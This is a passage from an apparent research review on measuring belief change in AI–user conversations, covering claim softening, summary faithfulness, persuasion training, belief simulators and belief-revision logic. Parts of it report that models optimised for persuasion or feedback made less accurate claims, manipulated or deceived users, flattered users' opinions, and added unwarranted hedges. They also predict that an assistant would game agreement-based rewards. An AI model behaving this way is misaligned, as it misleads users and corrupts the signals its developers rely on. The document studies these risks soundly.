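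| Dropped | Leaves it out | "The user agrees that in some cases remote teams do just as well." |

Scoping and retraction can look alike because both may produce a narrower claim. Liao and colleagues distinguish them by whether the new text explicitly denies the original claim. "On these benchmarks, our method outperforms the others" is scoped because it does not cover other benchmarks. Adding that the results do not show a general advantage would make it a retraction.

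If several labels fit, the tracker uses the one for the largest change to the claim, in the order retracted, dropped, weakened, scoped, strengthened, kept. This rule works for finding every retreat in a revised paper, but it would be risky in a scorer because it counts doubtful cases as changes of mind.

Let C be the set of all claims in the originals. For each model w, two rates summarise the labels:

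Ret(w) = (claims labelled retracted) / |C|

Soft(w) = (claims labelled weakened or scoped) / |C|

A dropped claim counts towards neither rate.

The right label for the remote-work dialogue is "kept", because the user agreed to a compatible statement and took nothing back. The scorer's entry, "abandoned original position", amounts to "retracted". A tracker that compared the user's opening message with their one-word answer would have to label the claim "dropped", because "yes" does not repeat it. The labels were designed for comparing two texts that are supposed to have the same content. In a conversation, people don't restate their view in every message, so leaving it out doesn't indicate that they have changed their mind.

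"Retracted" is also too broad a label for scoring changes of belief. Researchers who write that their results do not show something have withdrawn the claim, since a paper's claims are supposed to rest on its results. A user, however, can say, "I can't prove it, but remote work makes teams less productive," and believe it as firmly as before. A scorer that borrowed the six labels would need to distinguish "the user says this is false" from "the user says this is unproven".

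### How often the models softened or retracted claims

Liao and colleagues found that softening increased across the GPT series, but frequent retraction did not appear until GPT-6-astra. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |
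| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6-astra therefore retracted 38 of the 482 claims and Claude Opus 5.5 about two. Part of the difference may come from settings, since the GPT models from GPT-5.1 on ran with high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking in this comparison.

The wording of the request greatly affected how many claims the models softened. In a separate test, six of the models revised the same paragraphs under different instructions. When the prompt asked only for polishing, they softened 3 to 11% of claims. They softened 14 to 33% under three prompts that asked them to make the text hold up under peer review, address a reviewer's likely concerns, or survive harsh reviewers. When asked to maximise the chance of acceptance, they softened 11 to 20%.

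Prompts that never mentioned review could have much the same effect. GPT-6-astra softened 31% of claims both when told to make the paragraph scientifically accurate and when told to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants, although it retracted only about half as many under the second instruction. A developer might reasonably ask for an "accurate" summary of a user's view, but these results suggest some models could take this as a request to check whether the view is right. Asking what the user said, and how strongly they said it, seems safer.

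Criticism in the text raised the numbers further. In another experiment, the models reviewed a paragraph as a peer reviewer would and then revised it to address their own comments. After one round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25.3% of claims and GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8%, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. A transcript in which an assistant argues with a user also contains a lot of criticism, so a model summarising it might give weight to objections that the user never accepted. But the effect could be much smaller, because the revising models had instructions to address the comments and a summariser would not.

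Low retraction rates can also be misleading after repeated rewriting. Over three rounds, GPT-6-astra's rate fell from 25.3% to 17.4%, but the share of claims it had dropped rose from 8% to 30%. Liao and colleagues read 12 dropped claims from the later rounds of these chains and judged about a third of the deletions defensive. Around half of the 12 were lost because the model had turned the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope. A scorer that updates its summary after every message could lose the original claim in the same way, without any visible retraction.

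### When the model was right to retreat

The models may have been correcting researchers who had claimed too much. To find out, Liao and colleagues had two PhD students check GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers, which the model had not seen. The students judged 58 claims from the revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. The tracker had marked 46 of these claims as retracted.

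Both students called 18 of GPT-6-astra's changes retractions. They agreed that eight of these concerned claims that the paper overstated or contradicted, and that another eight concerned explanations the results neither confirmed nor refuted. There were none that both students thought concerned a supported claim. Both thought 13 of the 18 retractions were warranted and one was unnecessary.

The qualifications that models added were judged less favorably. The students checked 60 of them, from GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A redundant qualification gave a careful reader no new information, often because the original had already limited the claim.

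A record of someone's beliefs has to include their overstatements, so it makes no difference to a scorer whether the correction was a good one. Suppose the remote-work user's evidence is two bad years at one company. An editor would improve the claim by changing it to "remote work made teams at this company less productive", but a summariser who made the same change would misreport the user, who believes the general claim whether or not the evidence supports it.

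The changes do affect how readers see the writer. Four PhD students read GPT-6-astra's revisions of 20 paragraphs and rated how certain the researchers seemed, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.35 for polished versions and 3.38 for versions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. With four readers this is only suggestive, but they seem to have attributed the model's caution to the researchers, which is the mistake a scorer would make.

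A model acting as judge may even score the cautious version higher. When Liao and colleagues deleted only the unsupported qualifications from 144 revisions, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. The drop was larger when the deletions were longer, so some of it may reflect lost content. Still, training a summariser on a judge's scores for soundness could teach it to add hedges.

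### How far to trust the labels

The study's strongest validation is for a measure separate from the claim tracking, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled individual sentences to find qualifications with no basis in the material the writer had. Liao and colleagues tested this labelling by planting sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the planted qualifications (300 of 308) and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations (8 of 133). A second model's labels for unsupported qualifications matched its labels with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.66.

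Those figures are little evidence of whether the tracker can distinguish a weakened claim from a retracted one. To test this, the researchers had three models track the claims in 120 revisions again. Agreement with the original run on retractions was high when DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated the task (kappa 0.87), lower for Kimi-K2.6 (0.71) and poor for Qwen3-32B (0.35). The original run had marked 11 of the 762 claims as retracted, while Kimi and Qwen each marked 17. The kappas imply that Kimi's 17 included ten of the original 11, and that Qwen's included only five.

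Most of the disagreements were over whether phrases such as "does not by itself guarantee" weakened a claim or retracted it. This is the most important distinction for a scorer to get right. But all the trackers found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's revisions, so the ranking looks more reliable than the rates.

The students also classified fewer changes as retractions than the tracker did. Of the 58 changes in the check against the papers, the tracker classified 46 as retractions, at least one student classified 28 that way, and both students did so for 18. If the students' standard reduced the main result in the same proportion, GPT-6-astra's 7.9% would become roughly 3 to 5%. This estimate is rough because the sample came from a different prompt and included claims that the tracker had not marked as retracted.

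### Other models often make claims stronger

Not every model errs towards caution. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models preserve certainty when they paraphrase or rewrite findings from scientific papers and sentences from radiology reports. A sixth model judged whether the source or the rewrite expressed more certainty, and its judgments matched the human consensus better than the average annotator's did.

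Between 30 and 49% of rewrites changed the level of certainty, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Liao and colleagues found the opposite in recent GPT versions.

The results for GPT-5.4, one of the larger models, make the two studies easier to reconcile. When it rewrote scientific findings as news, it lowered the certainty of 31% of them and raised it in 15.1%, for a total of 46.1% changed. When it paraphrased radiology reports, it changed the certainty in 19% of cases and usually raised it (16.2% of all cases). The direction evidently depends on the task as well as the model, so nobody can assume that a summariser's errors will always be in the same direction.

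Models also drop the limits on a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries with their sources and reported that three prominent models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. Such a model could turn "most of the remote teams I've managed got less done" into "remote work makes teams less productive".

Either kind of error can create a false change of mind or hide a real one, depending on whether it affects the record of the start or the end of the conversation. The table assumes that the other record is correct.

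| | Summary too weak | Summary too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | Hides a real softening | Reports a softening that did not happen |
| Final position | Reports a softening that did not happen | Hides a real softening |

If a model weakened both summaries by the same amount, the errors would roughly cancel. They might not cancel if the model summarises the opening message before the argument and the final position after it, by which time the transcript contains the assistant's objections.

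### Summaries of opinions the model does not share

A model's view of a claim may affect how it reports the claim. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which models would accept in one version and reject in the other. Every model they tested summarised the document it agreed with more faithfully. With a plain instruction to summarise, the gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

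The gap almost vanished for political, historical and other contested topics on which the models had no confident belief, and remote work probably belongs with these. Models might be more likely to weaken the claim of a user who thinks the water company is hiding contamination. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37 to 46% of the time, mostly by hedging. That figure may overstate the risk to a scorer, because the study counts changing "confirmed" to "claims" as hedging. In a summary of someone's opinion, "the user claims the company is hiding contamination" is accurate and does not indicate doubt.

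Belem and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between a model's view of a scientific claim and whether the model raised or lowered the claim's certainty. The question is still open, and Zahraei and colleagues say they have not shown whether their result extends to dialogue.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying personal opinions in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave some of them access to a model. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who didn't have one. This doesn't show that the model weakened opinions people had stated, since many of the heavy users let it write most of the essay.

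The same study has a clearer example from an essay on self-driving cars. The student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Asked to correct only the grammar, a Claude Haiku model removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The first change made the conclusion firmer, and the second reversed the reason for it. A scorer that compared the two versions could report a stronger opinion or a change of mind, although the student's opinion had not changed.

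### Keeping the user's wording

Tools for checking summaries tend to look for overstatement. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, four of which cover only whether the summary makes a claim stronger or more definite than its source. The program in Kwon's *FACTWASH* (2026) compares what an AI system stores in memory with the original conversation. It catches lost hedges, as when "someone said Alice was promoted" becomes a plain statement that she was. But Kwon lists weakened claims among the changes the program does not check, so it would not flag a summary that added "may" to the remote-work user's claim.

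A summary of a conversation can also credit the user with the assistant's words. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for evaluating dialogue summaries, includes confusing the speakers and rewriting a question as a statement among its error types. Together, these errors could turn "Would you agree that in some cases remote teams do just as well?" into "The user argued that remote teams do just as well."

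Telling the model to preserve certainty helps somewhat. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their paraphrasing prompt, including one not to change the certainty of the original. The share of sentences with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the models then raised certainty about as often as they lowered it. The average error was therefore close to zero, but that is of little help to a scorer judging one user at a time, because two in five sentences were still wrong.

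Changing the format of the notes also helps. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), two models compressed invented notes that gave the certainty of a claim either in brackets or in a separate labelled field. Using the field raised the proportion of notes that kept the certainty from 14.4% to 30.3% with one model, and from 40.8% to 56.1% with the other. The space limits were severe, but even with the field, the models lost the certainty in about 70% and 44% of the notes. A scorer that depends on how strongly someone holds a view should therefore store their exact sentence where no model will rewrite it.

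## Models trained or scored on measured belief change

If a scorer has stored the user's exact sentence, the user can rate that sentence before and after the conversation, and a developer can reward the assistant for the difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested a version of this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Their three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and had 76,977 participants in the UK, counting people again if they took part more than once.

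### Ratings of statements written in advance

Each participant received a random political issue and rated three items about it from 0 to 100. They explained their view in writing, talked to a language model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the same items again. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. To measure persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, adjusting for initial ratings.

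The researchers took some of the positions from YouGov polls and had GPT-4o draft many of the others, which they then filtered by hand. The wording was set before the conversations began, so nothing said in them could influence it. In the conspiracy studies, by contrast, a model wrote the rated sentence for each participant and sometimes included the participant's evidence in it.

As with the conspiracy ratings, agreeing to a weaker claim doesn't count as a change of belief unless the rating also changes. But agreeing can still affect the rating indirectly. After ten minutes of discussing successful remote teams, the remote-work user might lower their rating of the original claim from 80 to 70 because exceptions are on their mind, while still believing that just as many teams suffer. Comparison with a control group that never discussed exceptions wouldn't reveal this error. The error is only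 ten points on the scale, though, which is much smaller than the error of recording that the user abandoned their position.

One drawback of fixed items is that they measure agreement with a researcher's statement, which the participant may never have thought about. An assistant that argues with users about their own opinions needs an item written for each user, based on what that user said. The developer then has to make sure the item is as strong as the user's claim, which was hard in the conspiracy studies.

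### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training for persuasion. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which predicted how much a participant's attitude would change given the conversation so far. At each turn the persuader drafted 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method chose among the persuader's replies without changing the persuader, so it was not reinforcement learning.

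With two open-weight Llama models, selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points, from a baseline of 7.3. Imitation had no significant effect (+0.26). For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, selection added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, possibly because their draft replies were too much alike. A simple model shows why that would matter. If the true effects of the drafts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the predictions have a correlation r with the true effects, the expected gain from picking the best of k drafts is

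gain = r × σ × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 drafts to 20 adds only 15% to the gain, whereas halving the variety of the drafts halves it.

Selection also made the Llama models less accurate, although nobody had asked them for false claims. The share of their factual claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.89 points. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people any better.

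The number of checkable claims mattered more. Comparing different prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. At that rate, the added claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. Unless the rate was much higher for these models, most of the gain came from some other feature of the chosen replies.

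The measure also affects which styles of conversation look effective. Of the eight prompts tested, the one that emphasised facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. A prompt for "deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the participant's own views, did worse than the plain instruction. A scorer that counted every yes might have ranked the prompts quite differently, because a model that asks many questions has more chances to get a yes.

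The reward model infers changes in belief from dialogue, so easy concessions could again be mistaken for belief change. In the training conversations, people who said "fair point" probably changed their ratings more than people who didn't, and a reward model could learn to score the phrase highly. This would do little harm when the system picks among 12 drafts, since all of them follow the same conversation and an earlier "fair point" raises every draft's score. But in reinforcement learning over whole conversations, the assistant could increase its reward by getting users to say "fair point", even if their ratings would not have changed. Hackenburg and colleagues could distinguish predicted from real persuasion because new participants rated the items themselves.

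### Estimating belief from the persuader's messages

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a proposition before a conversation, after each message they received, and at the end. GPT-5 argued for the side each participant leaned away from. In one group, 84 people discussed "Social media are making people stupid." About half of them barely moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The rest typically moved a long way early on and then drifted part of the way back, ending an average of 44 points closer. A reward based on their ratings after the first message or two would have overstated the lasting effect.

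Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people who rate the same proposition repeatedly may try to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

The belief tracing in the title refers to a simulated user that Moore and colleagues built. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of statements joined by probabilities, so that a change in one affects the others. They built networks for 27 propositions. The simulation works as follows:

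1. A language model lists four beliefs that would help explain why people accept or reject the proposition, and links them to it and to one another.
2. A second model scores every combination of true and false answers as a possible survey response from an American adult. These scores supply the probabilities in the network.
3. During the conversation, another model splits each of the persuader's messages into at most five claims. It records which beliefs each claim bears on, how relevant it is, whether it helps the persuader's side, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
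4. The program adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs, and the network carries the effect through to the proposition.
5. A model writes the simulated user's reply to match the new probabilities.

Step 4 uses three quantities for each claim: its relevance to the belief, r, from 0 to 1; its support for the persuader's side, p, from 0 to 1; and its rhetorical force on this particular simulated user, φ. The program calculates

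f = φ × r / 3

u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

If u is positive, the likelihood ratio is 1 + f × u, and if u is negative, it is 1 / (1 + f × |u|). When a claim supports a belief the persuader wants to strengthen, the program multiplies the odds on that belief by this ratio.

The simulated user's reply comes last, so agreement to a minor point can't move the estimate as it did in the remote-work dialogue. The model in step 3 receives earlier replies as context but extracts claims only from the persuader's message. This would be a serious weakness if a developer used the network to track a real person, because a user who answered "yes, some do" would get almost the same estimate as one who answered "no, not one of them does."

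The assistant's question, however, can move the estimate before the user answers it. Suppose the proposition is "remote teams do just as well" and the simulated user gives it a probability of 0.20. The assistant suggests that some remote teams do just as well. With invented values of f = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1.24. The result then depends on where the model in step 3 attaches the claim.

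- If the network contains the belief "some remote teams do just as well" and the simulated user already gives it 0.99, the ratio raises that to about 0.992. The probability of the proposition rises from 0.2000 to 0.2004.
- If the model attaches the claim to the proposition itself, the odds on the proposition rise from 0.25 to 0.31, and its probability rises to 0.24. If the assistant makes the same suggestion four times, the probability reaches 0.37.

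In the first case the network handles the concession correctly, because learning something you already believed should change almost nothing. But the network probably doesn't contain the belief that some remote teams do fine, because the instructions for step 1 call for beliefs that explain why people disagree about the proposition, and nearly everyone accepts this one. The model might then give the claim low relevance or ignore it, but it might also attach it to the proposition. Moore and colleagues did not test hedged claims like this one.

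One of the persuaders tested gave no arguments. At every turn it said "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. When the Bayesian network played the user, this persuader came last of six, behind five recent commercial and open-weight models. It came second when an ordinary language model played the user, and first when that model also had a description of the network in its prompt. A developer who trained an assistant against either version of the language-model user could reward it for repeating itself.

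One case suggests that some of the movement may not have been persuasion. A simulated user began with a belief of 0.03 in "Governments should have the right to censor the Internet", and its reported belief rose to 0.92 even though the persuader kept telling it that the proposition was false. A bare denial seems unlikely to have caused that rise. The model may have reported its agreement with the persuader's sentence instead of with the proposition. That would be the same kind of mix-up between two claims as in the remote-work dialogue.

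The network's fit to people's own ratings is less clear than its resistance to repetition. Moore and colleagues started each simulator with a real participant's beliefs and compared the outcome with that of another person who started in a similar position. Their error score averaged the errors in the final belief, in the related beliefs and in how far the related beliefs moved. On a scale where beliefs run from 0 to 1, the score was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both ordinary language models. All the data concerned one proposition, and Moore and colleagues call the result a "pilot signal". Using the second person's results as the prediction gave a slightly larger error (0.151), probably because individuals vary a lot and simulators tend to land near the average.

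### Changing sides and changing strength

Even with good ratings, a developer has to decide which change in them to reward. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* records changes of side and changes of strength separately, and its results show that the reply that scores best can depend on which of these is measured.

In the experiment, 304 people in the US judged factual claims and opinions, the latter taken from ChangeMyView. They placed a slider between 0% and 100%, read one AI response and moved the slider again if they wished. The slider could not rest on 50%, so everyone had to take a side. Subtracting 50 from each answer gives a belief x whose sign shows the side and whose size shows the strength. With a = 1 if the AI supported the claim and a = −1 if it opposed it, the paper defines

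belief switch = 1 if x(before) and x(after) have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = a × (x(after) − x(before))

It then sorts the answers into five categories.

| Category | What the participant did | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Crossed over to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Weakening | Disagreed with the AI throughout, but less strongly afterward | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement | Agreed with the AI throughout, and more strongly afterward | 28.7% |
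| Unchanged | Left the slider where it was | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's side | 19.3% |

A scorer that recorded "abandoned original position" whenever someone moved towards an opposing AI would mislabel people who weakened their position without flipping. These weakenings make up 30% of the flips and weakenings combined.

If an assistant could choose its own side and was rewarded for any positive shift in belief, it could do well by telling people they were right. Nearly half of the answers that moved towards the AI were reinforcements, in which the participant had agreed with it from the start. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the model a position to argue for, and Moore and colleagues by assigning it the side the participant leaned away from.

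Detailed responses with a neutral tone had the largest effects overall. Very confident wording shifted people along the scale but was less effective at getting them to switch sides. An assistant trained on shifts might therefore learn to sound more certain than one trained on switches. This is an inference, since the experiment used prewritten responses and did not train any models.

Some participants misread the AI's responses. After each response, they had to say which side they thought the AI had taken. When the researchers classified the answers by that perceived side, the share of deviations fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. Evidently, many of the people who had seemed to resist the AI had moved towards what they thought its view was. A user's yes can be misleading in the same way, because the user is agreeing with the question as they understood it.

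### Measuring a model's belief or a scripted user's

Some persuasion research measures belief change in language models. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another of debatable opinions and false factual claims. The model being persuaded rated its agreement with a fixed claim from 1 to 5. Bozdag and colleagues used these self-reports instead of having a separate model judge persuasiveness, which they found unreliable.

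They score an increase in agreement as a share of the largest increase possible:

score = (final − initial) / (5 − initial)

A listener model that moves from 2 ("oppose") to 4 ("support") scores 2/3, while one that moves from 4 to 5 ("completely support") scores 1. This makes sense if persuasion includes strengthening an existing opinion, as Bozdag and colleagues say it does. But a persuader could then average a higher score with listeners who already agreed with it than with listeners whose minds it changed.

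*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether an assistant keeps track of a user's opinions over 10 to 50 conversations. Annotators wrote 40% of the 2,400 fictional users' histories, and a language model generated the rest. Human annotators read each conversation and scored the user's stance from −1 to +1 on several aspects of the topic. They also had a log of any new evidence, so that the benchmark can distinguish revisions based on evidence from drift caused by the assistant's nudging.

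One of the benchmark's measures penalises exaggerated changes heavily. For a single aspect, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

accuracy = 1 − |assistant's estimate − true stance| / |previous stance − true stance|

Suppose new evidence moves a user from −0.8 to −0.6. An assistant that records −0.6 scores 1, one that keeps −0.8 scores 0, and one that decides the user has changed sides and records +0.2 scores 1 − 0.8/0.2 = −3. However, this measure covers only conversations in which the user revised a belief because of evidence. It would not detect the error in the remote-work dialogue, where the user merely agreed that some remote teams do well.

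The "true stance" is also a judgment that annotators made from a transcript. They agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could all have read too much into the same hedge, and the users are fictional, so they can't correct the annotators.

### How likely an assistant is to learn the easy question

None of these experiments rewarded a model for a user's agreement alone, so it is still a prediction that an assistant would learn to seek it, though research on optimising models against people's responses makes this plausible. Myakala and colleagues cite work by Sharma and others, which found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's preferences between replies supply the reward, are especially prone to endorse users' opinions, whether or not the facts support them. Moore and colleagues cite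 a 2024 paper by Marcus Williams and colleagues whose main finding is its title, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The prosecutor models that Wei, Desai and colleagues trained began to fabricate far more claims, and selection for persuasion made the Llama models a little less accurate, though nobody had asked for any of these behaviours.

An easy question wouldn't need to be common at first. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's draft replies ask for agreement to a weaker claim, and that the system picks the best of 12 drafts, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment. The chance that at least one of the 12 is an easy question is

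1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46

If the scorer ranks such questions highest, the user will get one in almost half of all turns. The chance of getting at least one over seven turns, the average conversation length in those experiments, is about 99%. This assumes the drafts are independent, which overstates the variety of replies from some models. Reinforcement learning would then make such questions more common among the drafts too.

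Rewarding an assistant for users' approval as well as for recorded changes of mind probably wouldn't stop it from seeking agreement to weaker claims. Users who catch the assistant in a fabrication may give it a bad rating, but few would mind being asked "Would you agree that in some cases remote teams do just as well?" because the question is polite and reasonable.

The main reason to doubt the prediction is that it depends on a scorer that gives full credit for a yes, and a developer who checks a sample of the recorded changes against users' own ratings should notice the problem quickly. A direct test would train two copies of the same assistant, one on the scores given to users' replies and the other on users' ratings of their original claims. If the prediction is right, the first copy should ask more hedged questions and get credit for more changes of mind, while its users' ratings move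 less.

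## How to check whether two propositions differ in content

A developer who checks a sample of recorded changes of mind has to decide which ones are real. For the remote-work dialogue, this means comparing the sentence the user agreed to with the claim they started from, and then finding out whether they still believe that claim. The procedure below is a proposal that combines logic, probability and methods from persuasion research:

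1. Write out the original claim and the conceded sentence in full, and have the user confirm the original before any argument starts.
2. Work out whether either sentence entails the other, and whether both can be true.
3. Estimate how many people who hold the original claim would have agreed to the conceded sentence anyway.
4. Ask the user about the original claim again, in the wording they confirmed.

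### Writing both sentences out in full

"Remote work makes teams less productive" doesn't say how many teams, which teams, or how sure the user is. The assistant should ask about all of this before it argues. Suppose the user gives these answers:

- Quantity: of 100 teams that go remote, about 80 get less done than they would in an office.
- Scope: teams at software companies like the user's own.
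- Certainty: 90% sure that it's more than half.

The original claim is then "At software companies like mine, more than half of the teams that go remote get less done than they would in an office," with a credence of 0.9. The conceded sentence, written out the same way, is "At least one remote team gets as much done as it would in an office." It has no limit on scope, so a single call centre in another country could make it true.

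It helps to record the user's certainty as a number, separate from the sentence that states the belief. If the number is 90%, the scorer knows in advance that the user should say yes if the assistant asks whether they could be wrong.

A program can flag some of the wording to check. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists hedges such as "might", "perhaps" and "probably", and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". Its program ignores a match if a negative such as "not" appears in the three words before it. But "in some cases" isn't on the list, so the program wouldn't flag the assistant's question. A scorer would need to add phrases that limit quantity and scope.

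Asking "about how many out of 100?" is safer than asking "do you mean every team?", because people sometimes accept universal claims that they should know are false. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Leslie and others in which people extended generics to universal claims such as "All ducks lay eggs", although male ducks don't. A user who hastily confirmed "every team" would seem to lose the argument as soon as one exception was found.

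These questions may change what the user believes. *Just the Facts* notes that elaborating on a belief can prompt reflection or expose gaps in understanding. The remote-work user might realise, while trying to give a number, that they have only seen three remote teams. The scorer should therefore ask the user to rate their confidence in the opening sentence before the questions and in the confirmed sentence after them. A fall in confidence at this stage may be real, but the assistant's arguments didn't cause it.

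### Comparing the two sentences

Here, O is the confirmed claim and S is the conceded sentence. The scorer has to check whether S must be true if O is, whether O must be true if S is, and whether both can be true together. In the table, O is "more than half of these teams get less done", and every sentence is about the same 100 teams.

| Relation | Example of S | Verdict if the user agrees to S |
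|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | "Fewer than half of them get at least as much done." | No revision. The user has repeated O in other words. |
| S is weaker | "Some of them get less done." | No revision. O already entails S. |
| S is stronger | "At least 90 of them get less done." | The user still holds O, and may now hold a more extreme view. |
| Compatible but independent | "Some of them get just as much done." | No revision of O. The user may have learned something new. |
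| Contradictory | "Most of them get just as much done." | A revision only if the user also gives up O. Otherwise their beliefs are inconsistent. |

The "yes" in the remote-work dialogue belongs in the "compatible but independent" row. O doesn't entail S, because all 100 teams could get less done. S doesn't entail O, because the teams that keep up could be the majority. Both can be true, as they were in the company where 80 of the 100 teams got less done. To record "abandoned original position", the scorer would have needed at least a "yes" to a sentence from the "contradictory" row.

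An independent sentence can still make the user less sure of O. The comparison can't show whether this happened, so the scorer should record no revision yet and ask about O again.

Whether two sentences conflict can depend on their scope. The user's claim, O, is about software companies like theirs, so "Most remote teams in the world get just as much done" need not contradict it, even though it sounds like a denial. The assistant should ask the user to withdraw one of the two only if both cover the same teams.

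### Giving up a claim without accepting its opposite

After a good argument, the user might say, "I don't know any more." They have given up O without accepting that remote teams do just as well. A scorer that can record only "still holds the claim" or "now holds the opposite" will misclassify them.

In the formal theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (AGM), this is a contraction of the user's belief set K by O, written K ÷ O. The success rule requires that the new set not contain O, unless O is a logical truth, which nobody can give up in this model. The inclusion rule requires that everything in the new set was already in K. Contraction therefore adds no beliefs, so a user who did not believe the negation of O beforehand does not believe it afterward. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes contraction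 as removing a belief without accepting its negation.

To go on to believe the opposite, the user has to add it, which completes a revision:

K ∗ ¬O = (K ÷ O) + ¬O

A scorer can record whether the user kept O, only gave it up, or gave it up and accepted ¬O. Bilgin and colleagues' way of storing beliefs would suit this record. Each of their debating language models has a list of sentences with strengths from 1 to 5, which it re-rates during the debate. A strength of zero means the sentence is not on the list. If O and ¬O are rated separately, a user who has given up O without accepting ¬O has zero for both.

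Real contraction also affects the user's other beliefs. Suppose the user believes that teams need unplanned conversations in person, and that if they need them, more than half will get less done when they go remote. These beliefs together entail O, so a user who gives up O must drop at least one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one version of the theory ranks beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and the least useful are given up first. The scorer can ask whether the user still holds both beliefs. A user who says they have given up O but still affirms both may have agreed out of politeness, or may not have thought it through.

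The theory's Recovery rule would be a poor guide for a scorer. It requires that if someone gives up a belief and later takes it back, they also regain every belief that they lost with it. The Encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a person believes that George is a criminal and a mass murderer. They give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they also have to give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that he is a shoplifter, and so a criminal after all. Under Recovery, they would have to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

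The same could happen with remote work. A user who gives up "some of these teams get less done" also has to give up O, which entails it. If they later hear of one team that slowed down, they should accept "some" again, but they have no reason to go back to "more than half". Recovery would restore O anyway. This is the scorer's error in reverse, because agreement to a weaker claim would count as a return to the stronger one. The scorer should not record a return to O until the user asserts it again.

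### How many people would have agreed anyway

A user who says yes to a claim is logically committed to whatever the claim entails. The yes can also be evidence of something the claim doesn't entail, such as a change of belief, but this evidence is weaker the more people would have said yes without changing their minds.

In an invented example, 1,000 users who hold O talk to the assistant, and 200 of them (20%) really revise that belief. Of these 200, 99% agree that some remote teams do just as well, but so do 90% of the other 800. When the scorer asks about O itself, 80% of the revisers reject it, as do 5% of the others, perhaps to end the conversation.

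| Answer | Revisers (200) | Non-revisers (800) | Share of these answers from revisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that some remote teams do just as well | 198 | 720 | 198 / 918 = 22% |
| Rejects the original claim | 160 | 40 | 160 / 200 = 80% |

Before any answer, the chance that a given user had revised their belief was 20%. The easy concession raises it to only about 22%, while rejection of the original claim raises it to 80%. The same calculation in odds is

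odds after the answer = odds before × (share of revisers who give it / share of non-revisers who give it)

The prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The concession multiplies them by 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, and the rejection multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16.

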